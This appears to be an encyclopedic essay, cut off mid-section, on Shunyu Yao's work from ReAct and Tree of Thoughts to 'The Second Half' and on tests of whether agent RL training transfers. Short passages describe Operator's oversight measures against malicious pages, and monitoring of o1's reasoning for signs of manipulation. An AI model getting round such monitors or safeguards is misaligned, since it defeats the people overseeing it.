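# Shunyu Yao, from ReAct prompting to "The Second Half": scaffolding and training in AI agents

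## From text games to ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, 2020–2023

Shunyu Yao is a computer scientist who co-wrote several of the early papers on language agents. A language agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that acts in an environment over several steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Yao, born in 1997, studied at Tsinghua University, began a doctorate at Princeton in 2019 and finished it in May 2024. Yao then worked at OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025, including on the agents Operator and Deep Research, and became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025, according to Tech Buzz China's researcher profile *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026). Another AI researcher named Shunyu Yao, at Google DeepMind, is a former theoretical physicist who worked on training coding agents at Anthropic.

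An agent's environment, such as a game, a website or a code repository, determines which actions the agent can take, what it observes afterwards and what reward, if any, it receives. A language model by itself only continues text, so to act as an agent it needs a prompt that describes the task and code that extracts the command from its output, runs it and adds the result to its input. The prompt and code together form the scaffold, or harness. The scaffold does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

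The alternative is to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent act, then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The model's prior is the knowledge and habits it has before RL starts, mostly from pre-training on text. Yao is best known for papers about scaffolds, but began with RL.

### CALM and the text games

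Yao took up language models on arriving at Princeton and meeting doctoral adviser Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of GPT-1, as Yao told the podcast Latent Space. OpenAI had just released GPT-2. Yao recalls in the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Language Agents* (2024) suggesting to Narasimhan that GPT-2 "should just solve text games", and adds that one of them, Zork1, was still unsolved five years later.

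In a text game, the player reads a description of a place and types a command. Zork1 recognises 697 words, so there are about 200 billion possible four-word commands, and nearly all of them do nothing. An RL agent that tries commands at random will hardly ever find a useful one. Many earlier agents therefore relied on the test software to supply a list of currently valid commands.

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, used two networks to choose commands. They fine-tuned the first, a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, on transcripts of people playing 590 games, none of which were among the 28 test games. Given the last two observations and the command between them, this network proposed 30 commands. The second, a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), chose one of the 30. It learned a value Q(o, a), an estimate of the future reward from giving command a after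 observation o. Training moved Q(o, a) towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best command available at the next step.

The combined agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score over the 28 games. The best earlier agent that worked without the list of valid commands was a program of handwritten rules, which averaged 5.6%. The combined agent's average dropped to 6.8% without GPT-2's pre-training, and to 1.8% when it chose randomly among the 30 proposals instead of using RL. A DRRN given the list averaged 13.0%.

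A single copy of GPT-2 proposed sensible commands in all 28 unfamiliar games, and Yao and colleagues avoided training it with RL so that it would not overfit to any one game. The DRRN, however, had to be trained from scratch on each game, which took a million steps of play. Yao's recollection in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half* that CALM did not transfer to new games is therefore true only of the DRRN.

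Yao and collaborators later tested what such a network had learned by replacing every observation and command with its hash, a string computed from the text that keeps none of the meaning. Changing one word of the text changes the whole string. Across 12 games, a DRRN agent scored 25% on the hashes and 21% on the real text. Yao concludes that the agent had memorised the games and used language only as a set of markers.

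A person new to Zork1 plays differently, reading that the door is nailed shut, concluding that the room itself is worth examining, and wondering what is under the rug. The player types none of this reasoning into the game, but it determines the next command. Yao's thesis therefore uses a narrower definition of a language agent than the one above, requiring the agent to get from observation to action by reasoning in language. Taking in and producing text is not enough, so CALM was not yet a language agent by this definition.

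### ReAct: thoughts as actions

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the agent write such reasoning down. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from the standard description of an agent. At step t it has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of its observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each next action from a permitted set A. ReAct enlarges this set to

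Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of all language. An action from A goes to the environment, which returns an observation. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation; its only effect is to lengthen the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). Since the model conditions on the whole context at the next step, the thought can still change what the agent does.

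An RL agent that starts from nothing would struggle to learn in this enlarged space, because L is unlimited and few of the sentences in it are helpful. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such learning "is difficult and requires strong language priors". So instead of training an agent from scratch, they used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, left its weights unchanged, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. A person made each example by solving a task and writing out thoughts alongside the actions.

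One of the tasks comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. The agent stands in a kitchen with cabinets, countertops, drawers and a sink, and has to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. Prompted without thoughts, PaLM opens drawer 1, finds a sponge and a spoon, and goes to the sink. The game's list of what is there doesn't include a pepper shaker, but the agent still tries to take one from the sink. The game returns "Nothing happens", and the agent issues the same command again.

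In the run with thoughts, the agent first writes that a pepper shaker is most likely to be in a cabinet or on a countertop. It checks these places in turn, finds the shaker on a countertop and takes it. It then writes that the shaker now has to go in the drawer. It walks there, finds the drawer closed, opens it and puts the shaker in. The first thought helped by drawing on pre-trained knowledge of where kitchen items usually are, and the second by keeping track of the task.

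Yao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. ALFWorld was one. WebShop, which Yao had helped to build, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. On these last two the agent could search for a page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. The comparison there was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but cannot look anything up. These were the scores in 2022, in per cent:

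| Benchmark | Acting only | ReAct | Chain-of-thought | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success | 45 | 71 | – | 37 |
| WebShop, success | 30.1 | 40.0 | – | 29.1 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 25.7 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 58.9 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 89.5 |

The acting-only prompts were the same examples with the thoughts deleted, so the difference between the first two columns comes from the thoughts. The difference is large in the household and shopping tasks and small in question answering. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain-of-thought, which had no access to Wikipedia. The ALFWorld figure of 71% is for the best of six prompts. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%, still a little above the best acting-only run.

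The content of the thoughts also mattered. When Yao and colleagues allowed only thoughts that restated the goal and the current subgoal, the best ALFWorld result was 53%. This agent often misjudged when a subgoal was complete or failed to work out where to look for an object.

The comparison with trained systems drew attention because one or two examples in a prompt had beaten training on thousands. The result holds for the baselines in the table. The ALFWorld baseline, BUTLER, had learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs for each kind of task. A footnote in the paper mentions a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on only 3,553 tasks, with much better results than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together. On WebShop, adding RL to imitation had not helped (28.7%, against 29.1% for imitation alone), so that baseline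 was not hard to beat either. Human experts succeeded there 59.6% of the time. In question answering, the specialised systems were far ahead of ReAct.

The prompt itself may also give away part of the solution. In ALFWorld, each task came with two solved examples of the same type, so an agent that had to put a shaker in a drawer had just been shown how to put other things in other places. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that such examples place a heavy burden on whoever writes the prompts and may not scale to domains with many kinds of problem. Its experiments also cast doubt on the idea that ReAct prompting brings out better reasoning.

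### How ReAct failed

To see why ReAct trailed chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures. They found none in ReAct's failures, but 47% of those were reasoning errors, against 16% for chain-of-thought. The model often got stuck in a loop, repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the decoding method always chose the most likely next word. Another 23% of ReAct's failures began with a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble finding another approach. Most of the remaining failures were correct answers that did not match the official wording.

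ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting had different weaknesses, so Yao and his colleagues combined them. If ReAct had no answer after a set number of steps, the system fell back on a majority vote among 21 chains of thought. This raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%. The reverse rule, which turned to ReAct when the vote was too divided, scored 64.6% on FEVER. Both rules are part of the scaffold, so they compensate for a fault in the model's behaviour without making the model less likely to get stuck the next time.

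### Tree of Thoughts: search in outside code

The next paper, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), moved much more of the work into code. A language model writes from left to right and does not go back, so one bad early step can ruin everything after it. To address this, the paper drew on AI research from the 1950s, in which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others described problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions. Each node is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], which contains the problem x and the thoughts so far. The designer chooses how large a thought should be, how the model proposes new ones, how it rates the resulting states, and which search algorithm to run.

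Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. A thought is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so a solution takes three thoughts.

1. The code gives the numbers to GPT-4 and asks for possible next steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
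2. For each candidate, the code asks GPT-4 in a separate prompt whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24: "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". GPT-4 may try out a few sums, or point out that the numbers are too small. The code collects three ratings per candidate.
3. The code keeps the five states with the best ratings and discards the rest. A good rating would eliminate 10, 13 and 13, from which 24 is out of reach.
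4. The cycle starts again from the survivors. From 4, 4 and 10 the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

This is breadth-first search, which advances several partial solutions side by side and so does not have to backtrack. For the paper's crossword puzzles, the code used depth-first search, which does backtrack. It followed the most promising word first, and when GPT-4 rated one of the remaining clues as impossible to fill, the code returned to the previous state and tried the next word.

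On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Part of the difference is that Tree of Thoughts makes many more attempts. To allow for this, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was correct. This raised the chain-of-thought score to 49%, which is generous because in practice something would have to pick out the correct chain. Tree of Thoughts still solved 45% when it kept one state per step instead of five, so rating the steps helped a great deal even without a wide search. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, or roughly the first three words, and chain-of-thought prompting has no check on partial solutions to catch such errors.

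In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 answered short questions while an ordinary program ran the search, deciding which states to keep, in what order to explore them and when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise lists the search algorithm as a component separate from the model. This separation means that either can be replaced independently and that no training is necessary. It also means that people supplied much of the problem-solving knowledge. They decided beforehand that a thought would be one equation and that three steps were enough, and for the creative-writing task in the same paper they had to design a different tree, in which GPT-4 voted among five plans. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes Tree of Thoughts among the ways to get more from a finished model, but notes that such a systematic search takes a lot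 of computation every time it runs.

### Early evidence for training

ReAct's experiments had meanwhile shown that smaller models did not learn to combine reasoning and acting from a handful of examples in a prompt. On PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA, behind chain-of-thought, acting only and a plain request for the answer. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, and did the same for the other three methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one.

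Their explanation is that fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought mostly makes a model memorise facts, some of them false, whereas fine-tuning on runs that include searches teaches it how to find facts, which helps with questions it has not seen before.

A year later Yao co-wrote *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a study devoted to this idea. The team observed that existing models had not been developed for use as agents, and that some advanced agents, including Tree of Thoughts, worked only with GPT-4, which made them slow and expensive. They had GPT-4 answer HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format with a Google search tool, kept 500 successful runs, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 14.8% with prompting to 26.2% after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4% to 39.2%, close to the 42.0% of GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt.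 Because the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 no longer needed examples in its prompt, the time per question fell from 9.0 seconds to 2.7.

The fine-tuned model also handled a broken search tool better. When the search returned "None" half of the time, prompted GPT-3.5 fell to 20.8%, while the fine-tuned version fell only to 33.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recover by imitating the GPT-4 runs, which included sensible reactions to failed searches. Unhelpful searches were among the main causes of failure in the original ReAct, and here fine-tuning reduced the damage without adding a rule to the scaffold.

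The benefit of fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. The Llama models could not even learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 examples. Other researchers repeated the set-up for *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024), using 162 successful runs from ChatGPT instead of 500 from GPT-4. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning scored 27.8%, compared with 32.0% for prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 283 runs were enough for fine-tuning to beat prompting.

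FireAct's results were weaker on tasks outside its training data. GPT-3.5 trained on HotpotQA did better than prompted GPT-3.5 on Bamboogle, a set of similar questions (44.0% against 40.8%). But the skill hardly carried over to StrategyQA or multiple-choice exam questions, even though these question-answering tasks differed only in the form of the answer. To address this, Chen and colleagues mixed several tasks into the training data. In their preliminary results, adding a task did not hurt performance on very different tasks, but did not necessarily improve it.

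The fine-tuned models learned only by imitating runs that a stronger model had already completed, and received no reward for their own attempts. The *ReAct* paper had ended by suggesting training on many tasks and combining the method with reinforcement learning, but FireAct tried only the first.

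## The argument of "The Second Half", April 2025

### OpenAI's agents trained with RL

In September 2024, three months after Yao arrived, OpenAI announced o1, the first of its o-series reasoning models. ReAct used worked examples to get an already trained model to write out its thoughts, whereas OpenAI used RL to train o1's thoughts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing. Models prompted with ReAct often could not do this. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think.

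Operator, released in January 2025, is an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the surrounding code adds a screenshot to the model's context. The model reasons in writing about what to do next and issues a click, a scroll or some typing. The code carries this out and takes another screenshot. This is ReAct's cycle with screenshots instead of text as the observations. The model was a version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning (imitating examples) taught it to read a screen and click accurately, and RL taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

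Deep research followed in February 2025. It searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. Its model was a version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says that RL on hard browsing tasks taught the model to plan a search and to backtrack. In Tree of Thoughts, outside code had handled the backtracking. Some of the training tasks had known answers and others came with a marking scheme, and a second model graded the attempts, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%, but deep research had a browser and a Python tool.

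Both products still had a lot of code around the model. Operator's code blocked certain websites, and on sensitive ones such as email it paused Operator whenever the user stopped watching. A separate model monitored the screen for suspicious content. Deep research ran its Python programs in a sandbox without internet access and could not construct web addresses freely, so that a malicious page could not make it leak private data. Most of this code limited or supervised the agent and did not choose its next step, unlike the search program in Tree of Thoughts.

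Yao worked on Operator and deep research but led neither. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists Yao as one of 18 core contributors, and the deep research announcement lists Yao as one of 13 core contributors to the research. Yao is also one of the many contributors credited on o3, but does not appear in OpenAI's credits for o1. None of these credits describes what each person did.

### Algorithm, environment and priors

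Yao based *The Second Half* on his talks at Stanford and Columbia. His central claim is that "RL finally generalizes", meaning that a single recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, using a mouse and keyboard, and answering questions at length. The recipe's ingredients are language pre-training, scale in data and computing power, and the combination of reasoning and acting.

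Yao starts with the three things an RL system needs: an environment, priors and an algorithm (the rule by which the agent learns from reward). He writes that researchers long worked mainly on the algorithm. The field's classic textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has almost nothing about environments or priors.

Deep RL, which uses large neural networks, made this neglect harder to justify, because an algorithm's success often depended heavily on the environment in which it was developed. OpenAI therefore built Gym, a standard collection of games for RL, and then World of Bits and Universe, which tried to turn the internet and the computer into games. Once every digital task was an environment, a good algorithm was supposed to be able to solve them all. OpenAI trained agents this way to play the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand. But it never came close to an agent that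 could use a computer or navigate the web, and an agent trained in one domain was no use in another.

In Yao's account, the missing piece was prior knowledge, which came from work unrelated to RL. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned common sense and language from text, and OpenAI could fine-tune such models into WebGPT, which browsed the web, and ChatGPT. This knowledge was much more useful for conversation than for games or computer control, which are further from anything in internet text. Yao had run into this problem with CALM, whose RL network had to learn each game from scratch.

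Reasoning lets an agent use what it knows from text in an unfamiliar game. The command "Open chest 3 with key 1" is specific to one game, but the thought that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that weapons may be in locked chests is ordinary English, so a pre-trained model can produce it in a game it has never seen. ReAct added such thoughts to the agent's permitted actions, which Yao counts as a change to the environment. With the right prior and environment, he writes, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part", and he concludes that researchers had their priorities in exactly the wrong order.

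OpenAI's own accounts partly support this. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the project began after the team saw training on mathematics, science and code improve results in other domains. In its post on o1, however, OpenAI credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and stresses how little data it needs. In the month of Yao's essay, OpenAI (2025) reported in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that ten times more computing power for RL had brought further clear gains. So "trivial" can only mean that no new idea was necessary. The training was a huge undertaking, and OpenAI has not published the algorithm, so outsiders cannot judge how simple it is.

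Operator's early results also show a limit to the generalization. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on an unfamiliar online text editor, which OpenAI attributed to the model's difficulty with interfaces that were rare in its training. It found a concert hall on a booking site in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt included hints about using the site, and in 3 of 10 without them.

Yao has not changed position since. In June 2026, in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey*, Yao called pre-training and the training that follows it a "universal hammer" and said that the algorithm is simple compared with getting the infrastructure and data right.

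### Thoughts and empty boxes

It is still odd that reasoning helps, since it adds an unlimited number of thoughts to the agent's options. Yao compares this to a game in which one of two boxes contains $1 million and the other is empty. A player who picks at random can expect $500,000, but if someone adds an infinite number of empty boxes, the player can expect nothing. Yao writes that in classical RL theory, adding reasoning is a "terrible deal" of this kind.

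But the comparison is not exact. Opening an empty box ends the game, whereas a player who has a useless thought can still open a box afterwards and has lost only time. A small calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how much this matters. Suppose each thought takes one step and each step of delay multiplies the prize by 0.99. The player has two boxes and k useless thoughts, and picks among all of these at random until a box is open. The value V of the game is then

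V = 2/(k + 2) × $500,000 + k/(k + 2) × 0.99 × V

The first term covers the chance of opening a box now, and the second covers the chance of having a useless thought and returning to the start one step later. Solving for V gives $1,000,000 / (2 + 0.01k). Replacing the k thoughts with k empty boxes gives a value of $1,000,000 / (k + 2).

| Options added | If they are empty boxes | If they are useless thoughts |
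|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 98 | $10,000 | about $336,000 |
| 9,998 | $100 | about $9,800 |

Useless thoughts do far less harm than empty boxes, but enough of them still ruin an agent's chance of winning. So Yao's worry is justified for an agent that picks its thoughts at random.

If one useful thought makes the player 90% likely to choose the right box, the game is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $891,000. Thinking until a useful thought comes beats guessing immediately as long as more than about 1.3% of thoughts are useful. Random strings of words would fall far below that threshold, but a model trained on a great deal of text about boxes, games and hiding places might be well above it. In this example, the prior helps only by raising the percentage of useful thoughts.

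Yao's own explanation is similar but less definite. The player has seen the "empty boxes" throughout life, in all kinds of games, and opening them prepares the player to find the money in this one. Yao adds that reasoning lets an agent use more computation on some decisions than on others, and apologises for "not fully making sense of it here". Two things remain unexplained. The explanation depends on the prior containing something relevant to the task, because thinking cannot help if the boxes look identical and nothing is known about who filled them. Even a prior that helps in many games does not guarantee that RL in one of them will improve the agent's thoughts in the others, so this has to be tested by experiment.

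### From solving tasks to choosing them

If the recipe is general, it changes which research is worth doing. In what Yao calls the first half of AI, researchers invented methods, showed that they improved benchmark scores, then built harder benchmarks and repeated the process. The methods got more attention than the benchmarks. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the workshop report for the translation benchmark used to first demonstrate it has about 1,300. Yao thinks this was fair, since methods were harder to invent than tasks and were useful far beyond the tasks they were tested on.

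Yao argues that a new method for one particular task might now improve its score by 5%, while the next o-series model improves it by 30% without targeting that task. Both figures are illustrations, not experimental results. Harder benchmarks help only briefly, he argues, because the recipe solves each one sooner than the last. OpenAI's results from that spring partly fit the argument. OpenAI reported a record for o3 on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in software repositories, without building a scaffold specially for the model. In May 2025, it also replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025, addendum on o3 Operator). But the general method's advantage was not always large. The first Operator model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, where the previous best was 22.0%. On two web benchmarks it scored 58.1% and 87.0%, against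 57.1% and 87.0% for the best agents built specifically for browsing.

"The Second Half" lists AI's victories at chess and Go, its exam results, and its gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics (IMO) and informatics (IOI). Yao argues that these successes had not changed the world much, at least as measured by GDP. He calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem in AI.

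The essay's claim of IMO gold was premature, since the first gold-level results came in July 2025, three months later. In the month the essay appeared, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, described Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as the first program to win any medal at the IMO, and it had reached the silver standard in 2024. The IOI claim was sounder, because by February 2025 o3 had reached gold level within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 had placed in the 49th percentile under that limit on the 2024 problems, and passed the gold threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. Yao's mistake about the IMO does little to weaken his argument, which depends on how fast the scores were rising.

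Yao suggests that the utility problem may arise simply because researchers test agents under conditions that differ from those of real work. One difference is that an agent in a test receives a task, carries it out alone and gets a score. In real customer service, nobody sends one enormous message and waits ten minutes for a complete answer. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and estimated that such questions cut the risk from its mistakes by about 90%. Yet in OpenAI's own tests of Operator, a sample OSWorld task tells the agent that the user won't be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation.

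One alternative is tau-bench, a benchmark Yao had co-written, in which the agent uses tools to help a customer played by a second language model. This keeps the test automatic, but the agent's score then depends partly on how well the second model plays the customer. OpenAI found that the simulated customer was prone to mistakes in the retail tasks, and also reported results with GPT-4.1 in that role because it follows instructions better than GPT-4o.

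Researchers also assume that tasks are independent, so they run an agent on, say, 500 tasks separately and average the results. A Google engineer gets better at fixing problems in the company's code as she gets to know it, but a software agent can fix many problems in the same repository without becoming more familiar with it. This criticism also applies to SWE-bench, another benchmark Yao co-wrote. Yao says that methods for long-term memory exist, but that academics lack benchmarks on which such memory would make a difference.

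For the second half, Yao proposes designing evaluations that reflect real usefulness, applying the recipe to them, and adding new components where it fails. Yao writes that the recipe is "guaranteed to work" under the old assumptions. This is a forecast stated as fact, but the practical advice does not depend on it. A benchmark that leaves out the user or the agent's memory cannot measure improvements in how the agent handles either, however long models take to solve it.

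### Sutton and Silver's alternative

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, one of the founders of RL, also believe that RL will soon matter much more. They cite ReAct on models that take actions, and count Operator among the early agents of the new era. But while Yao thinks human text supplied what RL was missing, they think it limits how far AI can go. They argue that AI has already used most of the high-quality text, or soon will, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition not in it. Further progress therefore has to come from experience, meaning data the agent generates by acting and observing what happens. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used RL to generate 100 million more, which it checked with a proof system.

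Silver and Sutton want rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who approves a health assistant's advice is predicting that it will work, whereas the user's sleep and resting heart rate show whether it did. An agent that learns from the expert's approval cannot discover a strategy the expert undervalues. The marking schemes for deep research fall short of this standard because they judge the report, not what happens to someone who relies on it.

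They are also sceptical of reasoning in human language, which is central to Yao's recipe. They argue that an agent trained on the thoughts and answers of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and that only interacting with the world could have corrected it. They expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking for themselves, but acknowledge that this could make AI harder to interpret. OpenAI values o1's written thoughts partly because people may be able to monitor them for signs of manipulation.

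In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented Sutton with an argument very close to Yao's. Patel said that imitating people gives a model a reasonable prior, so it gets some answers right, and RL can then build on those successes. Sutton rejected the word "prior". He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and that a model that only imitates text has no goal to make anything right or wrong. In his view, such a model predicts what a person would say, not what the world will do. When Patel pointed out that a model had already won IMO gold, Sutton replied that finding a proof is a matter of computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience.

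Sutton also said that although an AI system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn at scale, this had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to the human knowledge. The usual example of a system that succeeded without starting from human knowledge is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself.

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is a very short form of RL, with episodes one word fragment long, and that it obviously helps models learn from real outcomes later. The comparison with RL is loose, since a model in pre-training does not affect what comes next. The claim that imitation helps later learning is stronger, because once RL begins there is a goal, and the reward can test what the model learned beforehand. If pre-training makes success more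 frequent at that stage, it serves as a prior, whatever it is called. CALM provides direct, small-scale evidence, since it did worse without GPT-2's pre-training. AlphaProof also started from human proofs. Neither case rules out a ceiling later on, and AlphaZero shows that a human prior is unnecessary in a game with perfect rules and unlimited practice, though a web agent has neither.

Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience, and Silver's is called Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton, now at Oak Lab, has put the objection more narrowly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and objects mainly that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. This is close to Yao's complaint about the software agent that never gets to know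 a repository, but Yao would accept a memory that leaves the weights alone, such as notes that a scaffold saves and returns to the model. Silver and Sutton's paper also allowed for this, since a footnote counts adaptation within the context as learning, but Sutton now thinks the weights themselves have to change.

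## Tests of whether agent training carries over to new environments

### Three meanings of "generalizes"

Yao's claim that RL generalizes can mean that an agent trained on some tasks gets better at other tasks in the same environment, such as finding different products in the same shop. It can mean that training in one environment improves the agent in another, as when practice at shopping helps it look up facts. Or it can mean only that the same recipe works wherever a developer applies it, with separate training for each kind of task.

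The examples in *The Second Half* mostly support the last meaning. Operator and deep research show that one recipe works for both computer use and web research, but not that training in either domain helped in the other. Yet Yao found that OpenAI's earlier agents lacked transfer between environments. The deep research team recalled seeing such transfer from mathematics and code, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Two teams ran experiments to test for transfer in 2026, on much smaller models.

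### Five environments, one at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to act in the ReAct format. Their five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a simulated grid of rooms).

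Their algorithm was GRPO, now a common choice for language agents. The agent attempts each task eight times, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

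Within one environment, the training carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. Xi and colleagues split the tasks by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training on the easy WebShop tasks alone raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. In SearchQA, the equivalent score rose only from 10.4 to 21.1.

Transfer between environments was much weaker. These are the 7B model's scores out of 100, with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment:

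| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ALFWorld raised scores by 65.4 points there and by an average of 3.1 points in the other four environments. Across all five training runs, the average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, so training did carry over, but the effect was small.

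The largest gain in a new environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar and got irrelevant products. SearchQA taught it to search for the key details, which is also how to find a product. Training on BabyAI caused the largest loss, lowering the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI tells the agent which actions are available, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

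Training an agent in a second environment worked better than relying on transfer to it. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop agent on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 there, slightly more than an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Most of the 20 pairs of environments gave similar results, although the TextCraft agent lost nine points on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. Training on all five environments one after another gave about the same results as mixing their tasks from the start.

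These results favour the modest reading of Yao's claim. A developer can keep training one agent on new environments with little loss of performance on earlier ones, but this training is still needed because two environments did not reliably prepare an agent for a third. All three agents trained on TextCraft and then on WebShop, SearchQA or BabyAI did worse on ALFWorld after the second round of training than before it.

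### Training with and without thoughts

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a less favourable result with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated science laboratory SciWorld. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the team prepared two starting versions. They gave one a short round of RL in WebShop and trained the other to imitate expert runs in SciWorld and the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. The team then trained each version with RL in one environment and tested it in the rest. Success in the training environment rose every time, by 20 to 61 percentage points. Of the 18 scores in the other environments, 16 fell and two rose by 1.5 points or less.

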